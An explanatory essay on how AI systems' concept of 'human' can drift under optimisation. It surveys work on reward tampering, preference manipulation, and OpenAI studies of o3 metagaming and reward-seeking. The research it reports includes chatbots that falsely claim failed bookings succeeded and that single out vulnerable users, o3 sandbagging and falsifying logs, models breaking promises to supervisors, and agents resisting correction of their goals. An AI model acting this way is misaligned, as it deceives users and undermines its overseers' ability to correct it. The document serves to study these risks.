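A hypothetical care robot works on a hospital ward with 200 patients. Its first model of the world has only one feature, a human-shaped body, and its reward is the number of things that have it. A refined model adds two features, human cells and a mind that thinks and remembers as people do. Every patient has all three features and nothing else on the ward has any, so the reward is still 200 whichever feature it counts. Any weighted average of the three counts would also be 200, as long as the weights add up to one.

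A further refinement extends the model to the whole hospital, which also contains 5 mannequins, 40 dishes of human cells and 3 uploads.

| What the robot counts | On the ward | In the whole hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Human-shaped bodies | 200 | 205 |
| Things made of human cells | 200 | 240 |
| Minds like a person's | 200 | 203 |

All three rules fit the original reward perfectly, but they now disagree about 48 objects.

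The definition needs the word "natural" to exclude rules such as "count every body except that of the next patient admitted". That rule also agrees with everything the robot has seen, and if such rules were allowed, every reward would splinter as soon as anything new happened. The formal account excludes them by requiring refactorings to be simple, but it doesn't specify a measure of simplicity.

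The order of the refinements matters too. If the robot encounters the mannequins while it represents only bodies, it will count them without noticing any ambiguity. When it later learns about cells and minds, its reward already clearly refers to bodies, so nothing appears to splinter. To detect the problem, the robot would have to compare each new model with the one it had in training. Armstrong hopes that a system able to do this could become more cautious or ask for help, as part of extending its concepts to new cases.

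A critic objected that this account merges two different problems. A classifier that learned the wrong cue in training can fail on new pictures even though its model hasn't changed, and developers can reduce such failures by watching for unfamiliar inputs. When a system changes its own model, the safeguards need to be in the learning process. The critic also noted that in most neural networks the set of features never formally changes, because all the learning happens in the parameters. Whether such a network has had an ontological crisis or has only received unfamiliar input is therefore partly a matter of interpretation. The clearest examples of a crisis are still constructed ones, such as the corridor.

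### Natural abstractions and alien concepts

Ontological crises would be less worrying if every capable learner ended up with much the same category of "human". John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studies this possibility and discussed it in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world leads almost all learners to similar concepts. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth gives the example of trees, which form a pattern that recurs in many places. Looking at one tree tells an observer something about the others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could notice the pattern and find a concept for it useful.

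The same argument applies to people, who share an anatomy, a range of illnesses and many habits. A system that has to predict what happens in a city would do badly without a category for them. But the argument is strongest for typical members. Knowledge of ordinary people helps to predict what an uploaded mind will say but not what will damage it, so a learner that has to predict conversation and one that has to predict harm might reasonably classify it differently.

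*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* gives three reasons to expect an advanced AI's concepts to differ from ours. There may be many ways to divide up reality, and we may use ours because of human needs and human brains. Unfamiliar concepts may be more useful for hard scientific problems. The world may also be very different from our picture of it, in which case a better model would be less like ours. The extra computation required by exotic models could discourage their use, although a good new concept can also reduce the computation needed.

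The essay argues that this is more likely to happen to some concepts than others. Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter, but nobody has found a better way to pick out dogs. The essay treats people as the same kind of everyday category, and argues that a system that has learned to recognise them is unlikely to drift towards an alien concept of them. It still identifies a risk that an AI could stop believing in human beings altogether, as a person might decide that dogs are only an illusion.

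This defence works less well for principals. One of the essay's examples of a concept invented for a particular purpose is the pawn in chess. A piece of wood is a pawn only because the players treat it as one. A principal is more like a pawn than a dog, because the status depends on arrangements such as a contract or an account setting. A learner is unlikely to discover that category unless its task depends on those arrangements. Ye and colleagues found that language models represent who is speaking largely by style, which is consistent with this because style, unlike authority, is a regular pattern in text.

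Separately trained networks that represented people in similar ways would be evidence for Wentworth's hypothesis, but only if the similarity came from the world. Language models learn from much the same human writing, so their categories could match one another's, and ours, because they absorbed categories that people had already made. Similarity on ordinary examples would also be weak evidence of similarity on uploads or people in stasis, which are rare or absent in the training data.

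### The pointers problem

Even if an AI has a category that matches ours, its goal must still refer to the right thing. Wentworth models a person as choosing actions that maximise

E[u(X)]

where u is what the person values, E is an average over the person's uncertainty, and X stands mostly for latent variables, things the person infers and can't observe directly. The happiness of a stranger is one of these. People see faces and hear voices, but they care about whether the stranger is actually happy, including strangers they will never meet.

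The pointers problem is the question of what, if anything, the variables in a person's model of the world correspond to in the real world or in another agent's model. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants ghosts to be happy, and doesn't merely want to believe that they are. If ghosts don't exist, this desire makes sense only within that person's model.

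An AI that adopted the person's model of the world would make poor predictions wherever that model was wrong, but the things the person cares about might not appear in a better model. Wentworth considers this the main conceptual barrier to building AI systems that do what people want.

Asking people to judge outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because they can judge only what they notice. In one of Wentworth's examples, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person overlooks a quiet genocide in one world and ranks another low because a news photograph shows mass graves. The AI concludes that people dislike news about mass killing, so it favours worlds where killings go unreported.

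Another writer doubts that any general formula could find the right correspondences, because how to translate a person's values also depends on what that person wants. Two people who agree on every fact about uploads could reasonably want different translations of "human".

### Can a machine find the correspondence by itself?

An informal argument concludes that no automated method can be guaranteed to extend people's judgements from easy cases to harder ones. The argument concerns a network that predicts what will happen in a vault, and a question that people can answer only in easy cases, such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" An automated ontology identifier would use people's answers and the network's internal calculations to produce a "reporter" that also handles some harder cases. The reporter must never answer yes when the truth is no, and it must correctly answer yes in at least one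 case that people can't judge.

Suppose such a method exists. Developers could add the reporter's reliable new answers to the easy cases and run the method again. Each round would extend the answers a little further, as long as the developers could keep finding networks whose calculations were relevant to the remaining cases. If the process ran to completion, the final reporter would answer every case correctly. To do so, it would have to extend human concepts to situations nobody had imagined, and how to extend a concept depends on what people value. But the original data contained only answers to simple factual questions. The argument's proponents don't see where the information about values could have come from, although they admit they haven't found a formal proof.

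Critics replied that repetition can't create information. More rounds won't settle a hard case unless the easy cases already contain enough evidence, and then a single good calculation could settle it. The proponents largely agree. They describe the repeated process only to show how much the two guarantees would imply, and they leave open how much information the easy cases contain.

Another reply is that certainty isn't required. If a reporter is wrong once in every 1,024 cases, labelling 524,288 new cases would introduce about 512 errors, and later rounds would train on those errors. A method whose confidence fell with each extension would avoid the paradox, because it would have little confidence left when it reached the strangest cases.

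Steady improvement may also leave a reporter far short of a complete answer. One critic considered a reporter that judges whether essays are about astrology. In each round it might learn to ignore one more blank space at the end of an essay, so it could improve forever without learning anything more about astrology.

Another critic suggested that a reporter could also decline to answer ambiguous questions. An AI could choose plans that clearly kept people safe and avoid those that led to doubtful cases, without having to decide whether every arrangement of molecules was a person.

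The proponents doubt that a system could tell which cases were uncertain without knowing what people value. They imagine a robot surgeon that replaces a dog's body with its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. Doing the same to a diamond would leave it just as good as before. A cautious designer could forbid mirror images of living things, but would have to think of that possibility first.

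## When changing the category or the people is the cheapest way to score

When "human" can be defined in several ways and a system's score depends on which definition it uses, optimisation pushes the system towards the one that makes a high score easiest to get.

In an invented example, a system looks after 100 people, and its score is the fraction of those it counts as human who are satisfied. Sixty are satisfied, so it scores 0.6. With a lot of work, it could satisfy 20 more and score 0.8. It could score 1 by no longer counting the 40 unsatisfied people as human, or by changing them until they were content with what they already had.

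### Redrawing the boundary

*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (Davis, 2021) argues that an agent has a reason to draw its categories badly when it values features of its model of the world, rather than how well the model predicts some set of facts. An agent that wants accurate predictions will redraw a category only if the new boundary predicts better, but one that wants its model to contain a high proportion of satisfied humans can get that by editing the model.

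Davis illustrates this with a factory that sorts objects on a conveyor belt. Forty-eight per cent are "bleggs", which are blue, egg-shaped and rich in vanadium. Another 48 per cent are "rubes", which have none of these features, and the rest are oddities. A classifier labels each object, and other machines use the label to predict its colour, shape and vanadium content. Davis measures label quality by the average squared error of those predictions, which is 13.63 with no labels and 1.38 with the natural ones.

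The engineer who programs the classifier also owns part of the firm that supplies the objects. The factory pays the supplier two dollars for each object labelled a blegg and one dollar for each labelled a rube. If the engineer stretches the boundary so that some rube-like objects count as bleggs, the predictions get worse and the supplier earns more. Davis combines the two effects by subtracting the revenue in cents from the squared error, so a lower total is better for the engineer.

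| Labels | Squared error | Revenue per object, in cents | Error minus revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 1.38 | 144.00 | −142.62 |
| Stretched | 4.12 | 155.69 | −151.57 |

Stretching the category boundary a little is safer than calling every object a blegg. The extreme version would be best if only revenue mattered, but somebody would notice and fire the engineer, whereas the factory can cope with a few badly sorted objects. Similarly, a system that stopped counting three dissatisfied people as human would be harder to catch than one that stopped counting 40.

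What people care about determines which features matter to a category, which is why cooks and botanists grouped tomatoes differently. Davis therefore doesn't claim that categories should be free of values, and designers can have good moral reasons to include uploads in the category "human". A payment for each use of the label is a different sort of reason, because it gives designers no information about uploads.

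One objection is that an agent might prefer an odd boundary and accept the worse predictions. Davis agrees that no rule of rationality forbids this, but compares it to lying. Suppose a dealer delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver, then explains that "gold" includes silver bars with odd serial numbers. An ordinary liar would have left the buyer with the same metal and the same receipt. Davis calls it wireheading when an agent misleads itself in this way, making its picture of the world look good instead of improving the world.

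The factory is a constructed case. It shows that the incentive can exist, but it gives no evidence of how often trained systems respond to it.

### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A sufficiently capable agent might be able to edit the formula that defines its goal, including any definition of "human" in it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an idealised agent would do so. At each step, their agent acts on the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. Utility lies between 0 and 1 and is discounted by a constant factor γ with each later step.

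Three kinds of agent evaluate the future differently. A hedonistic agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have at that time. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that modifying itself won't change how it behaves. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that changing its goal will change its behaviour.

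For example, suppose the system with 100 people can either keep its category and satisfy 80 people at every step, or redraw the category around the 60 who are already satisfied and neglect the rest from then on. With γ at 0.9, a constant utility of c per step is worth c/(1 − 0.9), or 10c, in total.

| Agent | Value of keeping the category | Value of redrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 8 | 10 |
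| Ignorant | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | 8 | 6 |

The hedonistic agent redraws the category because its later self will see only satisfied humans. The ignorant agent expects to go on helping all 100 people either way, so it is indifferent and might redraw the category by accident. The realistic agent foresees that its later self would neglect 40 people it now counts as human, so it leaves the category unchanged.

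Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to adopt a utility function that gives every situation the maximum score. An ignorant agent calculates the same value whether or not it changes itself. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, or rule for choosing actions, every policy it later adopts will still choose the best actions by its original utility function. Hibbard, who had proposed learning human happiness from faces, proved an earlier result of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He assumed that the agent changes itself only if it strictly gains by doing so, an assumption that Everitt and colleagues removed.

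In one example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug in its text interface that lets it enter a command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A realistic agent wouldn't enter the command, because it cares about winning at chess when it makes the decision, and its later self would have no reason to win.

This protection covers the utility function but not the information it receives. The same agent might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reported wins that never happened. So it matters where engineers put the definition of "human". A realistic agent has reason to preserve the definition if it is part of the utility function, but if a separate classifier counts the humans and passes the total to the utility function, the agent can gain by corrupting the classifier.

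The theorem also doesn't help if the category was wrong to begin with. Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function and assume that it captures what the designers want. Asimov's Solarian robots recognised humans by their accent. A realistic agent with that definition would keep it and resist anyone who tried to correct it, because by its current definition the correction would make its later self waste effort on things that aren't human. Everitt and colleagues list this resistance as a drawback of realistic agents. They add that an agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns would want to stop itself from learning.

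These proofs are about agents that have an explicit utility function and know exactly what each change to themselves would do. We would need empirical evidence to know whether a trained neural network evaluates its future in any of these three ways.

### Making people easier to predict

A realistic agent that won't change its definition of "human" may still change the people who fit it. If it can make the 40 dissatisfied people content with what they have, it gets the maximum score under its present utility function.

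Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study a version of this problem in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the inputs it later receives. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its readers more predictable. It might make them more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hardest to predict. In the invented example, if 30 of the dissatisfied people left, the score would rise from 0.6 to about 0.86 without anyone being better off.

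Such effects can also be desirable. A collision alarm is meant to make its own predictions false by changing how drivers behave.

An algorithm can have an incentive to change people and never respond to it. A recommender that learns only from the immediate click cannot learn how today's article affects who reads tomorrow. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and they tested whether changing the training method could reveal it. In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the agent half a point now and gains it one point at the next step. An agent trained to maximise only its present reward should therefore defect, and agents trained with a simple algorithm nearly always did.

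The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Many agents now cooperated, although the rewards were the same. The copying step favoured learners that benefited from their own earlier cooperation, so it could select for foresight that the individual learners lacked.

They also simulated a news service. Each article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers used the service more or less depending on how much they liked the top story. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Once accuracy passed 60 per cent, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows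 only that the choice of training method can increase it.

Their remedy was to rotate the learners among copies of the environment, so that a learner rarely benefited from its own changes. This nearly always worked in the simple tests but was ineffective in the news simulation.

### Which version of the person to satisfy

When a system can alter what a person wants, "do what the person wants" no longer describes a single goal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds a variable θ, the person's state of mind, to the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning. θ includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's action a can change both the situation s and the state of mind θ, with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) of leading to situation s′ and state of mind θ′. Each state of mind has its own reward function R_θ.

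In the simplest example, Bob has two states of mind. In his natural state, he assigns a value of 10 to a step in which the AI leaves him alone and −100 to a step in which it shows him conspiracy theories. Showing him the theories turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who assigns −100 to being left alone and 100 to seeing more theories. If the AI leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state.

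Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings over H steps, with each rating based on his state of mind at the start of that step. Leaving him alone throughout scores 10H. Showing him theories at every step scores −100 the first time and 100 each time after that, for a total of −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100H − 200.

| Steps | Always leaving Bob alone | Always showing him theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
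| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From three steps onwards, changing Bob's preferences scores higher than satisfying his original ones, but the same three steps are worth −300 by the standards of his natural state.

Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and only a deliberate act of influence can move them, permanently, from one to the other. If the average long-run reward is higher after the move than it could be without it, every optimal strategy over a long enough period influences the person. Shortening the period removes that incentive but can create others. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks immediately and loses the reader's trust only later.

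Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him here, but if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when he first encountered the system, it would lock those preferences in. Relying on original preferences doesn't rule out influence either. In another of their examples, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, so a system that served his original ambition would push him into misery.

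Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective allows only behaviour that every version of the person would rate at least as highly as having no AI. In Bob's case, it allows the AI only to leave him alone.

The rewards and transitions alone don't determine which version should count. Carroll and colleagues use the same ones for Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercise, but is glad of the nudges once she has started. Many people would want the system to influence Diana but not Bob, and no general formula that uses only the rewards and transitions can give both results. Knowing that Bob is the principal therefore isn't enough, because somebody still has to decide which of his preferences have authority.

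### Training a chatbot on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of behaviour in language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. After every round, the researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback and collected new conversations.

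In one of the four settings, users asked for help with a booking, and the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users tended to rate the chatbot lower when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to discourage them from travelling. In the other three, users wanted support for a harmful habit, advice on whether to try something harmful, or agreement with their politics. When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the chatbot learned it within a few rounds.

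Real users are unlikely to be so uniform, so Williams and colleagues made only some users in the therapy setting open to manipulation. The background text for these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their harmful habits. The other users' background text described them as independent, and they didn't reward such encouragement. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to identify them from the background text and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

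The chatbot had split the category "user" in two, although its developers intended one standard for everybody. A test of average behaviour could easily miss this, because a random sample of 50 users would include no vulnerable users about 36 per cent of the time. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harm only a little. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

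The simulation made targeting easier than it might be with real users, because the researchers wrote the signs of vulnerability into the users' backgrounds. The therapy conversations were also only one exchange long. The chatbot found people who would already reward bad advice, and it had no chance to make an independent person dependent over several months, which would be closer to Bob's case. The experiment doesn't establish whether the model was reward-seeking or had only learned habits that happened to earn approval.

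### Evidence from real users

Williams and colleagues cite cases in which developers already retrain deployed chatbots on user feedback, and recommender systems have long worked in a similar way. Carroll and colleagues point to clickbait and flattery by chatbots as documented behaviour that fits their theory. But a chatbot could also learn to flatter because paid raters liked it, so flattery doesn't prove that a system gained by changing anyone's preferences.

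In 2025 the theory was still much more developed than the field evidence. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) write that preference change through interaction with AI has had "surprisingly little empirical attention", and that much of what researchers know about how people interact with computers comes from single-session experiments. They make a theoretical argument, but also cite some observations of deployed systems. Users of Character AI, a service that offers artificial companions, spent about four times as long in conversation as users of ChatGPT, according to a 2023 report. Other studies link companion chatbots to relief from loneliness for some users, and to addiction, depression and anxiety for others.

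These observations show that some people become attached to chatbots, but not that training on approval caused the attachment. Lonely people may seek out companions, and Kirk and colleagues note that people grew attached even to ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed fixed rules and learned nothing from its users. A developer could test whether the training is responsible by randomly assigning people to versions of a chatbot trained with and without user feedback, and recording what they wanted before they started and again some months later.

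## How reinforcement learning can put the grader in the user's place

A system trained on people's approval can raise its score by changing what people see, without changing what they want. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and asked which behaviour was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers and trained the robots to score well on it. OpenAI's post about the work describes a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to stop between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers then added visual cues to make depth easier to judge.

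The people meant to reward the hand for grasping, but they could judge only how its movements looked on camera. The hand tried many movements, and training strengthened the ones that looked right. The program controlling the hand did not need to represent the camera or the people watching.

A more capable system might form an internal representation of its grader, meaning whatever assigns its score in training or testing. The grader may be a person, a learned model or a program, such as the automated tests that check a coding model's work. Once a system can predict what its grader rewards, it can aim for that directly, even if its user or developer wants something else.

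### Satisfying the person or producing the signal

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argue that an agent can't determine from reward data what it should aim at. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the state of the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent might conclude that its reward is the number on the box, or that it is the number the camera reads. As long as nothing blocks the camera, both hypotheses predict every reward correctly.

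The same ambiguity arises when a person gives a reward because she is satisfied. The data fit the goals "satisfy the person" and "produce the signal" equally well, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them, because the agent can receive a reward only as a signal.

However, the agent can run an experiment by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. The reward will jump to 1, because the camera determines the reward, and the agent will have learned that its reward depends on the camera's signal.

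An invented calculation shows why a planning agent might try this even if it thought the signal hypothesis unlikely. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step and each later step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. Working forever is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.99), or 60. If the agent spends one step on the paper and the signal hypothesis is right, it can collect 1 at every step, for a total of 100. If the hypothesis is wrong, it loses one step of work and gets 59.4. With a probability p that the signal hypothesis is right, the experiment is worth trying when

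40p > 0.6(1 − p)

which is true for any p above about 1.5 per cent.

Cohen and colleagues state six assumptions, which in plainer words are:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards "satisfy the person" over "produce the signal".
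4. Finding out which hypothesis is right costs little.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to an agent that tampers with its reward. The last two make the tampering dangerous, because an agent trying to protect its reward signal for as long as possible could always use more energy and would compete with people for it.

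Critics can question most of these assumptions. The third is about inductive bias, and an agent may never arrive at either of the two hypotheses. The CoinRun agents that ran to the right, for example, learned neither to get the coin nor to maximise reward. The fourth fails if somebody is likely to notice the paper and switch the agent off. The fifth and sixth are very general claims about ability that nobody can test at present.

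A more basic objection is that the argument describes an agent that studies its past rewards to work out its goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning needn't produce such an agent. Reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and a network can have habits that earned reward without representing reward. An agent that never covered the camera in training would never have been rewarded for doing so. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained models come to represent their graders and act on their estimates of what those graders want.

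### Metagaming in o3's training

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a chain of thought before it answers. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post for OpenAI, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied how that reasoning changed during a part of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training.

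The word "metagaming" comes from tabletop games, where it means choosing a character's action with knowledge from outside the game. A model is metagaming if it reasons about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario it has been given. In one test, o3 had to answer questions without using code for the calculations. It considered using code anyway, then decided against it because somebody inspecting the conversation would see.

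A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in use. In one chain of thought, for example, o3 used "the evaluation" and "the training environment" interchangeably. A model can also be wrong about what the grader will reward.

On alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over this period, although the training included no alignment tasks. On tests of engineering ability, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the wider sense, as judged by a language model that read the chains of thought, rose on both kinds of test.

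Schoen and Nitishinskaya considered whether metagaming rose only because the model was thinking for longer. In a test called Log Falsification, where a model is pressured to hide readings above a legal limit, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. In another test, the model learned that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased a good deal during training, but not in a version where a score below the threshold would block deployment. The model seems to have thought more about whether it was being evaluated when the answer affected what it should do.

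The meanings of some words changed too. The model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" early in training. Later it used them more often, and a larger share of those uses referred to something outside the scenario that was observing or scoring it. The researchers found these words only through extensive manual review. An automatic search for "grader" or "reward" would have missed them, and a search for "scoreboard" would have been misleading early in training, when the word more often meant something inside the scenario. The model also came to use "Redwood", a research organisation's name, for almost anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. In the five tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied most closely, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI".

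This is some evidence that the model had a loose category of overseers and didn't carefully separate the company that trained it from other organisations or from an unseen scoring program. But a model's choice of words may not reflect the concepts it acts on. More metagaming didn't reliably come with worse behaviour. In one test, the rate of misaligned actions went up and down during training and ended close to where it began. Some models that learned to cheat in training have gone on to misbehave much more broadly, but the researchers found no sign of that here.

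### What later training removed

Between this stage and its release, o3 went through safety training. The table compares the percentage of responses containing metagaming or a misaligned action before and after this training.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in released o3 | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions in released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1 | 58.3 | not given | not given |
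| Sandbagging QA | 23.5 | 54.5 | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Log Falsification | 54.9 | 2.7 | 95.2 | 0.7 |

Metagaming hardly fell in the Impossible Coding Task, where a model can't do what it has been asked and may falsely claim that it has. In Sandbagging QA, where a high score blocks deployment, metagaming more than doubled and the model underperformed on purpose more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe such increases as rare.

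The apparent success on Log Falsification has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to report honestly for good reasons, or it may still have been thinking about its grader but stopped writing this down. Safety training can reward a model for correctly guessing that the grader wants honesty, just as earlier training rewarded it for guessing what else the grader wanted. Reading the model's chains of thought can't show which happened, and the researchers were still working on a way to tell.

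Metagaming also occurs in ordinary use, though rarely. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 per cent of sampled conversations inside OpenAI with Codex, the company's coding agent, and in about 0.03 per cent of sampled ChatGPT turns from public traffic. The two samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable.

### Teaching two copies opposite facts

A model could work out what its grader wants and then do something else, so Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. They call a model reward-seeking if it has some idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the grader rewards, and they treat this as a matter of degree. By this definition, the simulated hand wasn't reward-seeking, even though its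 pose was misleading.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 from the capabilities training for a random odd number. The prompt also contained what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Prompts like this are a poor basis for measurement because a capable model may suspect a trick. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model would then give the same answer as one that cared about users.

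The researchers instead changed what models believed by training them on invented documents, such as company memos, news articles, style guides and academic papers, all written as if a certain fact were true. One set described an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to programs with single quotation marks. Each set contained about 4,600 documents, or some 10 million tokens. The documents described only somebody's preferences and never showed an AI system acting on them, so that a model couldn't just copy the behaviour.

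Teaching a model only about the grader didn't work. A model that aimed to please users might learn that the grader favours single quotation marks, infer that users probably like them too, and switch to please them. Early experiments produced this kind of inference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read about an invented European regulation on code and reasoned that the leadership must want it to comply.

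Every model in the main experiments therefore learned about two authorities that wanted opposite things. One copy learned that the grader prefers a feature f and that the other authority, D, prefers its opposite, ¬f. A second copy of the same model learned the reverse. The grader gap is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

where R is the share of a copy's programs that have feature f, G_f means that the copy learned that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means that it learned that the other authority prefers the opposite.

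For example, let f be single quotation marks and let D be users. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of programs with single quotation marks.

| Model | Grader wants single, users want double | Grader wants double, users want single | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards the grader | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Leans towards users | 40 | 70 | −30 |
| Always keeps its old habit | 90 | 90 | 0 |

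A strong habit cancels out because it affects both copies equally. So does any tendency for a model to move towards whatever its documents discuss, since both sets discuss both kinds of quotation mark.

Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate p with log(p/(1 − p)) before subtracting. For the model that leans towards the grader, the odds of single quotation marks are 70/30 in one copy and 40/60 in the other. The first odds are 3.5 times the second, so the gap is log 3.5, or about 1.25. The researchers also add one imaginary program of each kind to the counts, to avoid infinite values when a rate is 0 or 100 per cent. With 100 programs per copy, this changes the gap to 1.23.

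The log-odds scale makes rare and common features comparable. If a model raised its use of a rare feature from 1 to 5 per cent, the gap would be only four percentage points but about 1.65 in log-odds.

### The gap during o3's training

The researchers took four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3, from early to late in its capabilities training. They chose three matters of coding style in which neither of two options is better: the type of quotation mark, the way of building a list and the way of handling errors. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. The researchers trained 36 new copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

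Averaged over the 14 sets, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities rose from the early to the late checkpoints. Given the number of samples, the probability that the late gap was larger was 1.000 in each case. The gaps for pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to anything it read about an authority.

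The controls shifted slightly, and the analysis gave a probability of 0.98 that the model had moved towards users and away from EU law. The main trend was clear in short Python exercises but much less clear in a set of longer programming exercises. In tasks that combined coding with an ethical dilemma, the probability that the grader had gained on users was only 0.17.

The choice of quotation mark gives a clean measurement because it doesn't matter which one a model uses. For the same reason, it doesn't show that a model would go along with a grader that favoured something the developer had good reason to forbid.

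### Promises and falsified logs

To test a more serious conflict, Højmark and colleagues wrote documents about honesty. One copy of each model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the opposite. In the test, a model needs a file-editing tool to finish a coding task, but must first promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy made the promise and then broke it.

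| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | about 4.2 |

The log-odds figures follow from the percentages, each of which comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it thought the grader wanted than the earlier checkpoint's did. A similar difference appeared in a version of Log Falsification.

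The late checkpoint was already breaking promises at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to do that. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it started. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made promises more prominent in general, which would affect both copies and so wouldn't explain the gap between them.

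The 9 per cent suggests that a model can become much more honest once it believes that honesty will be rewarded, which a developer might find encouraging. But the leadership in that condition wanted the task finished, so the model was again siding with the grader. If it later came to believe that nobody was checking for honesty, it might stop keeping its promises.

### Models whose disposition was known

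This kind of measurement needs testing on models for which the right answer is known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they instructed the model to act for the chosen authority, kept the attempts in which it did, and rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that authority looked like its own aim. They then trained the model on these edited attempts.

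In the short Python exercises, the method identified the right authority for all three. When the grader-pleasing model had to choose between the grader's preferred way of building a list and the users', it favoured the grader's by 81 points. The method did less well with the user-pleasing model, which scored slightly on the grader's side in three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this more to the model than to the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and the user-pleasing version had learned its role least well. Compared with the original, it had moved towards users in all four sets.

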